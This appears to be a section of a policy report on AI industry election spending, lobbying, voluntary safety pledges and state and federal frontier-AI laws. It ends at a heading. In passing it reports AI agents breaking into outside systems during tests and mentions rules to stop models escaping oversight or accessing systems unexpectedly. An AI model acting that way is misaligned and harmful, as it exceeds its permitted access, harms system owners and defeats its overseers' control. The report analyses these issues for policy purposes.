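Most of the AI industry's election money has gone through Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light regulation. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. It has spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, and $8 million opposing Democrats, with nearly all of the $8 million spent against one candidate in New York, according to the tracker Citation Needed.

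Anthropic has funded the opposing side. It gave Public First Action, a non-profit linked to three super PACs that support AI safety rules, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic said the group opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026). The non-profit does not have to name its donors, so the public knows about these gifts largely because Anthropic chose to announce the first one.

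Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI donors gave both sides a total of more than $180 million before the midterm elections. The center, which wants stricter limits on political money, writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". Up to late June 2026, groups supporting safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups supporting lighter ones $22 million, according to figures reported by Fortune (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, was therefore wrong about election spending when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, Leading the Future, which supports lighter rules, had raised far more and kept much of it for the autumn.

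The public can see how much money is spent more easily than what it pays for. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission in May, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had routed payments through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

### The reporting rule that the government withdrew

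On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department, acting under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, proposed requiring companies to report to it every quarter on their most advanced models. The rule would have covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and what safety tests had found about dangerous abilities. Officials said they needed the information to prevent "dangerous accidents". The Trump administration withdrew the rule in late 2025, before it had taken effect.

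In September 2026, Freddy Brewster of the investigative outlet The Lever compared the rule's history with gifts to MAGA Inc. and described the pattern as "money in, regulations out". Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026) lists the gifts. The donors were Altman's company, Brockman, Elon Musk and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. The table also shows what Trump and his administration had said and done about AI rules.

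| Date | Policy | Gift to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's AI order | |
| September 2024 | The Commerce Department proposes the rule | |
| January 2025, before the inauguration | | $5 million from Tools for Humanity |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance criticises "hand-wringing about safety" | |
| March 2025 | | $9 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
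| June 2025 | | $5 million from Elon Musk |
| September 2025 | | $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Late 2025 | The administration withdraws the rule | |

The withdrawal came less than three months after the Brockmans' gift, but the rule had lost most of its support long before. Of the $44 million in the table, $39 million arrived after Trump had revoked the order that called for the rule. He had promised to revoke it more than a year before the first of these gifts, and his party's 2024 platform repeated the promise. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes Vance's speech in Paris, which expressed a view then common among Trump's officials, that people greatly exaggerated the dangers of AI. Officials who believed that would have had little reason to finish the rule, regardless of who gave to MAGA Inc.

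However, the proposal stayed on the government's regulatory agenda for most of 2025, so its end was perhaps not a formality. The Commerce Department could have kept the rule without Biden's order, because the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from companies important to national security. Brewster describes a pressure campaign against the rule by AI companies that now say they have always welcomed federal regulation. If Brewster is right, the companies may have helped to kill the rule by argument, which could be regulatory capture without being a bargain.

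Still, the timing is very weak evidence that the gifts contributed to the withdrawal. An investigator might start with a 30 percent estimate that they did. If the rule had a 95 percent chance of being withdrawn without the gifts and a 99 percent chance with them, learning of the withdrawal would raise that estimate to only 31 percent. A message in which an official mentioned the rule and the donation together would raise it far more, but nobody has published one.

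The Brockmans are also unlikely to have given so much just to spare OpenAI this one rule. Filing a quarterly report would have cost the company little, and the administration had already revoked the order and was not threatening to require one. If the gift was meant to buy anything, it was more likely general goodwill from a president who could also decide on data centre permits, export licences and federal contracts. Such an understanding would be much harder to detect than a trade over a single rule.

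The 2024 election provides a better case for the influence of money. Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans win, and Trump revoked the federal government's main AI safety order on his first day in office. Trump had promised to do this before Musk endorsed him, so the money probably didn't change his mind, but it may have helped him win. Like the invented case of the developer that helped elect a governor, this could be capture without a bargain, although Musk had many reasons to back Trump besides AI.

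### What research on political money has found

Researchers have long struggled to tell whether donations change legislators' votes or go to legislators who already agree with the donors. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, donations had no statistically significant effect on votes or appeared to move them away from what the donors wanted. In their own analysis, a legislator's votes depended almost entirely on her party, her own beliefs and her constituents. They also noted that companies gave very little compared with the value of the policies at stake. Companies should have given far more if donations reliably bought policies, so they concluded that most donors give because they like taking part in politics.

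A link between donations and votes does not show that the donations changed the votes, because donors may give to politicians who already agree with them. According to the Brennan Center, Altman gave the legal maximum to Senator Thom Tillis, the only senator who did not vote to strip a freeze on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill. The vote to remove the freeze was 99 to 1 (The Next Web, 2026). A study of that vote could find a link between Altman's money and support for the freeze even if his money changed no votes.

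This research offers only limited reassurance about the gifts to MAGA Inc. The studies mostly concerned donations from political committees, which could give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election. A $25 million gift is 5,000 times as large. The studies also focused on recorded votes, when voters and party leaders watch a legislator most closely, but no member of Congress voted on the reporting rule. An official can leave a proposal on the agenda for a year and then withdraw it without having to defend the decision to anyone.

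Money may also affect whom officials listen to, even if it doesn't change votes. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The requests randomly described them as either local constituents or local donors. Senior officials, including members of Congress and their chiefs of staff, made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the members as donors.

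The offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, so the result can't be explained by donors giving to politicians who were already their friends. But Kalla and Broockman measured only access, not what the officials did afterwards. The donors were also ordinary local people. Someone who has given a super PAC millions of dollars presumably has no trouble getting a meeting, but he might have had no trouble before he gave either, since presidents take calls from the heads of very large companies anyway.

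### The phone calls of May 2026

Access to Trump seems to have changed a decision about frontier AI in May 2026. He was due to sign an executive order on Thursday 21 May that would have set up a voluntary government review of the most powerful models, lasting up to 90 days, before their release. The White House had invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to watch. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, and Trump called off the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also attributes the change to the industry's leaders.

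Trump's own explanation was that he disliked parts of the text. He said the United States was leading China in AI and that he didn't "want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of that lead (Fortune, 2026). His explanation is compatible with the account of the calls, since Zuckerberg and Musk may have persuaded him with that argument.

The order of events is much better evidence of influence here than it is for the reporting rule. The White House had already sent the invitations, so Trump would probably have signed if nobody had called. But the evidence suggests that people with access persuaded him, and there is no sign that anyone mentioned money. Musk was a major donor and Zuckerberg's company spent the most on lobbying of any technology company, though either man might have got through to the president without spending anything.

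The concession also proved small. Trump signed an order with a voluntary vetting process in early June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The callers won a delay of about two weeks, along with any changes to the text. The government then imposed the much stricter release controls of that summer before officials had put the order into practice.

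### A primary in Manhattan

Leading the Future spent more to defeat Alex Bores than it spent against any other supporter of AI regulation. Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, the network bought advertisements attacking him, and groups that favoured safety rules defended him.

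Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35 percent to 39.1. Groups supporting Bores had spent $19.26 million, against $8.15 million by Leading the Future, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Earle reports that groups affiliated with Anthropic accounted for about $10 million of the money for Bores, and The Verge Today (2026) mentions a super PAC tied to a donor named Larsen among the other spenders.

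The side with more AI money therefore lost, but that is weak evidence that the money hardly mattered, because Lasher had other help. He was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together with Leading the Future's spending, that came to about $18 million, almost as much as the groups supporting Bores spent. Because the totals were so close, the result is little guide to what would have happened if only one side had spent.

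The two networks' records in other races don't settle the question either. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, CNBC reported. Public First Action had won everywhere except in Bores's district. Both sides could have such good records only by backing candidates in different races. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune that the New York race was the only one so far in which both sides had fought over the same seat. A group that wants grateful friends in Congress also has good reason to support people who are likely to win anyway. After 35 elections, Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

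Bores's defeat could still discourage other politicians from sponsoring AI laws, whatever the reason he lost. There is little sign of this in Congress, where members had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills by October 2026. POGO cites an estimate that about half aim to reduce harms. But introducing a bill is easy, and fear of the super PACs would be more likely to show when a committee decides whether to bring a strict bill to a vote.

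The attack may also have partly backfired. It made Bores nationally known, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. In Peltzman's model, officials give an industry less when more voters are watching.

### Companies that gave and were investigated anyway

Donations by OpenAI's leaders did not keep the company from being subpoenaed. Its president had given $25 million to the main pro-Trump super PAC, and its chief executive had given to the inauguration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, still sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported that people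 at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The president could probably have stopped the FTC's investigation, because in June the Supreme Court had upheld his removal of an FTC commissioner, which left the agency much less independent of the White House. The inquiry continued, which is evidence against a general promise to leave OpenAI alone. It is weaker evidence against a narrower deal, because an investigation under existing consumer law creates no new safety rule and may end without a penalty. An open investigation also gives officials something to withdraw later, as McChesney's account of rent extraction would predict, though nothing so far suggests that anyone has asked the companies for money to end it.

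Comparing how the FTC treats Anthropic and OpenAI would be a better test. Anthropic has paid for election campaigns against the administration's allies on AI policy, while OpenAI's leaders have supported the president. If the FTC dropped its case against OpenAI and pursued Anthropic over similar conduct, the donations would become a credible explanation. So far, both companies remain under investigation.

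Other requests have failed too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down development together, and that the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging". Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June, executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised release controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed.

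The collapse of the earlier rules may have made those controls worse for the companies. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that officials who had dismissed the risks had not prepared and had hired none of the experts they needed, so approvals had become "almost vibes-based". The Commerce Department's reporting rule would have given officials regular information about the models they were now holding back.

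## Have voluntary pledges been traded for the absence of binding federal law?

A company that wants to avoid a law can offer a promise instead of a donation, and it spends nothing until it has to keep the promise. In September 2026, six AI companies made safety promises at the White House, while Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI. But the promises can only have replaced a law if Congress would otherwise have passed one.

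### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can prevent a law by restraining themselves. Citizens who want a law must organise, study the subject and lobby, all of which takes time and money. If companies have already cut most of their pollution, a law would add too little to justify that effort and expense, and the citizens give up. The companies in this model deter their opponents by making them better off, whereas a company usually keeps a rival out of its market by making entry less profitable, for example by building a factory large enough to win a price war.

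Take the testing rule from earlier in this report, which would spare the public $30 billion of expected harm. Suppose a campaign for it would cost $2 billion and have a 10 percent chance of success. On average it would gain the public $3 billion, so it is worth running. Now suppose the companies pledge to run tests that prevent $10 billion of the harm. A law would then add only $20 billion, and a 10 percent chance of that is worth $2 billion, no more than the campaign costs. To stop the campaign, a pledge must prevent at least

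H − c / p

where *H* is the harm the law would prevent, *c* is the cost of the campaign and *p* is its chance of success.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Smallest pledge that stops it | Net value of the campaign if there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None needed | Not worth running |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | $26 billion | $13 billion |

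At 10 percent, the public gives up a campaign worth $1 billion and gets $10 billion of protection. Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which everyone gains this way, including the money saved on political fights.

The public gains only if the companies do what they promised. If a pledge that looked like $10 billion of protection delivers $500 million, the public would have done better to campaign for a law. When a law has a 50 percent chance of passing, the public loses if the pledge delivers less than $13 billion, so an empty promise does more damage when a law is likely. Companies can also offer a weaker pledge if they make the campaign more expensive. If a super PAC raised the campaign's cost to $2.5 billion, a pledge worth $5 billion would be enough when a law has a 10 percent chance.

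Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups. This fits the model, but members of those groups are also customers and neighbours, who can pressure a company without any law. Innes and Sam (2008) list other motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, including avoiding boycotts and lawsuits, attracting fewer inspections, and prompting stricter standards that hurt rivals. An AI company likewise has its own reasons to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers.

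Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, also developed a less flattering account. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that voluntary agreements can be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a stronger policy impossible. A pledge of this kind does not displace a law, because the law could not have passed anyway. Deciding which account fits AI requires knowing how likely a law was before the companies made their pledges.

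### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also influence a law's prospects through the safety techniques they develop. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. As an example of avoidance, they describe Google telling the European Union in 2021 that privacy technology would keep the company from seeing some training data, making it hard to prove that the data met the proposed rules.

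Yew and Judge's main example of changing a future law is model testing. Several developers have promised to add specified safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous when they explain these promises, but as immature when they discuss legislation. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a California bill that the immaturity of testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that the science was young and that officials should help it mature. Yew and Judge argue that research meant to improve the tests then makes the voluntary promises look more credible while legislation is delayed.

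They do not argue that the techniques fail to make models safer. Nor do they show that any legislature dropped a bill because of these arguments, so their paper is better evidence that companies could use this strategy than that it worked. Amodei also had a point, because tests of dangerous abilities were crude in 2024 and a statute that named particular tests could have locked in bad methods. But a test that is too unreliable for a statute is also too unreliable for deciding when a company must keep its own promise. A law can avoid locking in bad methods by requiring developers to take reasonable care without specifying which tests to use.

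### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would protect the models from theft. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. The pledges did not stop Biden from acting three months later, when he signed the executive order that led to the Commerce Department's reporting rule, but Congress passed no legislation on these issues.

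AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* is more suspicious. The institute, which is critical of large technology companies, notes that the companies cooperated with federal testers in 2024 while the industry fought a narrow California safety bill that same year. This contrast shows that parts of the industry preferred voluntary arrangements to binding ones, but not that they made a federal law less likely.

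### The accord of September 2026

In September 2026 the pressure on the companies was much greater. AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed.

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

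Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the accord requires each company to set up internal controls, form a team to oversee them, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee review the findings. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. A company could therefore fail its audit without the public learning of it.

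The accord originally had no dates either, but the White House announced some on 3 December after its AI task force met with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

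The companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. These are the companies' own internal standards, so a company that set itself an easy one could pass an honest audit. Each company also chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

Like many of the English food and alcohol pledges, the accord probably added little to existing commitments, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because Amodei and Altman had committed earlier that month to giving outside evaluators access. It may have added more for Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

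It is harder to say what the companies received. Ten days before the signing, Trump promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He made this apparent concession publicly, before the accord existed, and Lau and colleagues report no condition attached to it. The same month he had called AI safety warnings a "hoax", so he may not have needed persuading. The companies got a public endorsement from the president and an answer to critics who wanted a law. A company sued after an accident might also use its audits as evidence that it had taken care, although a broken pledge would help the plaintiff.

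The accord could even lead to regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If it did, the companies would be subject to binding law, but they would have had a head start in shaping it.

### What politicians offered for preemption

Companies that want to avoid rules altogether also need relief from the states, several of which have passed AI safety laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed an explicit trade in its advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan. Companies would voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned, in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures. The proposal had all three parts of a light-touch bargain, with a promise as the transfer and preemption as the concession. But it was only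 a proposal, and later attempts at preemption took other forms.

| Attempt | What supporters offered in return | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May 2025 | In the Senate version, broadband money for states that complied | The Senate removed it in July, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order against state laws, December 2025 | Nothing binding | It could not repeal state laws, and Congress has not done so |
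| House draft, June 2026 | Federal safety duties, audits and fines | Congress has not passed it |
| White House package, June 2026 | Child-safety, likeness and age-verification laws | Congress has not passed it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a federal power to block models | Talks stalled before the elections |

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill. NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that the Senate removed it after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She said Congress could not block state laws until it passed a privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had introduced. Safety pledges from AI companies would not have met either condition.

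Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he also asked for a legislative proposal to send to Congress. The resulting National Policy Framework (White House, 2026) had not become law.

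The House draft came closest to the hypothetical trade described earlier, in which a national standard is exchanged for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it with four colleagues on 4 June 2026. Under its terms, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they guard against a model escaping oversight inside the company.

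The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day could reach $365 million a year. In the earlier example, complying with the testing rule cost each developer about $200 million a year. The maximum fine would make breaking the rule unprofitable only if the government caught and fully punished more than 55 percent of violations.

Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of three states, keeping their protections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers and letting state attorneys general enforce them. If so, the public would lose few existing rules, but it would lose the chance to get stricter ones from a state if the federal rules proved too weak. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the bill turned a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's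 home state. A legislator could reasonably accept the trade if she valued three years of uniform rules more than the chance of stricter state ones, but AI can change a great deal in three years.

The same month, the White House tried to win over senators by offering laws they wanted on other subjects. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the package would have blocked state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses), and an age-verification requirement. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium over the lack of the Kids Online Safety Act, led the drafting. Free-speech groups objected.

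This package was an explicit bargain, but politicians were making it with each other. AI developers would have received the concession and given up nothing beyond the cost of complying with the new laws. The three laws might have made children safer online, but none would have required anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The public would have given up its state protections without gaining any protection against an AI catastrophe.

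### The Senate draft and the power to block

The Senate draft offered much stronger safety requirements in return for preemption. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated it with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would have given developers a "duty of care" to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. The government could also have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, though that decision could have been challenged in federal court.

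Such a law would have been stricter in important ways than the state laws it replaced, so the companies would have accepted release approval in exchange for preemption. How strict it was in practice would have depended on who ran the safety tests, which the senators disagreed about. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies had run the tests themselves, any decision to block a release would have relied on evidence from the company seeking it.

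Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that the senators had not published the bill's text and that one source for its terms was a lobbyist involved in the talks. The lobbyist could therefore influence the draft before the public saw it, but this does not show that the lobbyist weakened it.

### Did the accord displace the Senate bill?

September 2026 is the best test of the two theories because the Senate talks and the companies' promises overlapped. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Amodei and Altman made their commitments around 12 September, and the accord followed on the 29th. This is roughly what Maxwell and colleagues would predict, with companies offering more as a law becomes more likely.

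But the talks were in trouble before the companies offered anything. A day after Gold's first report, her *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go. On 28 September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Early the next morning, hours before the ceremony, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

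The senators may have known that an accord was coming, and some may have welcomed a reason to wait. But the bill and the promises also had a common cause. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. The resignation and the break-ins put pressure on the companies at the same time, so they might have made promises even if no senator had proposed a law.

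Other explanations for the lack of a law are at least as good. Trump opposed binding rules, and the Senate was about to leave for the campaign. Many policymakers also believe that safety rules would help China win the AI race, a belief that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises. On this evidence, the pledges probably filled a gap that Congress would have left anyway in 2026, which fits Lyon's account of weak agreements.

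Voluntary arrangements can still delay a law by keeping legislators uninformed. The White House did not publish the framework for the voluntary model reviews that Trump ordered in June. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed full access while writing a law. Legislators will find it harder to point out gaps in the reviews if they don't know what the reviews cover.

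### After the November elections

A federal law became more likely in November, when Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. This suggests investors expected the new Congress to be costly for the industry, though they may have been as worried about limits on data centres as about safety rules.

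Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for a light federal law, because anything heavier would need enough votes to override a veto. Democrats could also refuse a light law and leave the states free to act, which would deny the companies preemption for at least two more years.

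In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies should make stronger promises when the threat of legislation is greater. The deadlines of 3 December came a month after the elections, which fits the model, but the accord had no dates and would have needed them anyway. If Trump vetoed a strict bill and cited the accord, that would not settle whether the promises had displaced a law, because he would probably veto such a bill regardless. If a senator who supported the duty of care in September dropped it in 2027 and cited the companies' audits as the reason, that would be stronger evidence that they had.

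## What did industry pressure change in the laws of California, New York and the European Union?

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI, each after several public drafts. How much the companies gained depends on which draft is compared with the final law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed no specific duties on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's June 2023 version placed safety duties on all of the large models it called "foundation models", and the final law placed them only on the most powerful. Developers therefore ended up with more regulation than the Commission first proposed but less than the Parliament wanted.

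### California's first bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. A new state agency, called the Board of Frontier Models in a California State Assembly analysis, would have overseen the system.

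OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, an unusual step for a state bill (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Supporters included Elon Musk, more than 100 employees of AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern AI.

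Anthropic made the most specific requests. In July 2024 it wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The changes it wanted included penalising developers for harm they had caused rather than for inadequate precautions, and dropping a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August Wiener dropped the division, keeping only the smaller board, and limited penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

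This comes close to a light-touch bargain, with political support as the transfer and a weaker bill as the concession. It was also routine and public, since "support if amended" is a standard position for groups that lobby the California legislature. The public could have gained from it if, for example, the amendments made the bill a fifth less valuable but raised its chance of becoming law from 40 to 60 percent.

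Other changes addressed the concerns of people with no stake in the big developers. University researchers and open-source programmers feared being liable for models they had only adapted, so Wiener exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model.

OpenAI offered no such trade. It argued that safety rules should come from the federal government and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. A threat to leave can work much like a transfer, because the state keeps the jobs and tax revenue only if it gives way. But this threat was weak, since the bill applied to any developer that did business in California and moving offices to Texas would not have helped. Newsom may have worried anyway. He began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

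Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly analysis quotes, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but asked for rules better informed by evidence about how AI was developing. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection probably did not decide the veto, because a year later he signed a law that was also limited to the largest models.

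### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report favoured more disclosure by developers and independent checks on those disclosures. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a modest measure on whistleblowers and public computing. In July he turned it into a disclosure bill for the largest companies, and his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the experts' recommendations.

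The largest difference between the two bills is that SB 1047 would have forbidden unreasonable risks, whereas SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage risk. The companies gained from that change, but independent experts had also recommended disclosure. Some of those experts had closer ties to the industry than others. Fei-Fei Li had published an article against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

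The amendments to SB 53 between July and September 2025 are harder to attribute to expert advice. A second analysis by the California State Assembly lists them. The legislature removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. It raised the annual revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. The July draft had no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and told the state's technology department to make recommendations to legislators instead.

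*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by technology companies. The loss of the audits fits that explanation best, because the governor's own experts had wanted outside verification. The draft had also allowed more than four years for qualified auditors to appear, though few existed in 2025. The higher revenue threshold, by contrast, mainly helped smaller developers and their investors, because it made no difference to OpenAI, Google or Meta, whose revenues were far above it.

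Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer who came across a danger outside her own duties would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

OpenAI made a more ambitious request, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed certain federal or international frameworks. It did so in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, which the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds criticises in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. Signing either the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency would have been enough. Both are voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty by making a promise. The legislature agreed only that the state may accept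 a federal rule on reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as California's.

The penalties also fell sharply. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies with the main duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

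Companies had lobbyists, arguments and an expert report that partly suited them. Donations could also have helped, but the drafts would not show that. Persuasion is enough to explain most of the changes, though on audits companies would have had to persuade legislators to go against the advice of the governor's own experts.

### New York's renegotiated law

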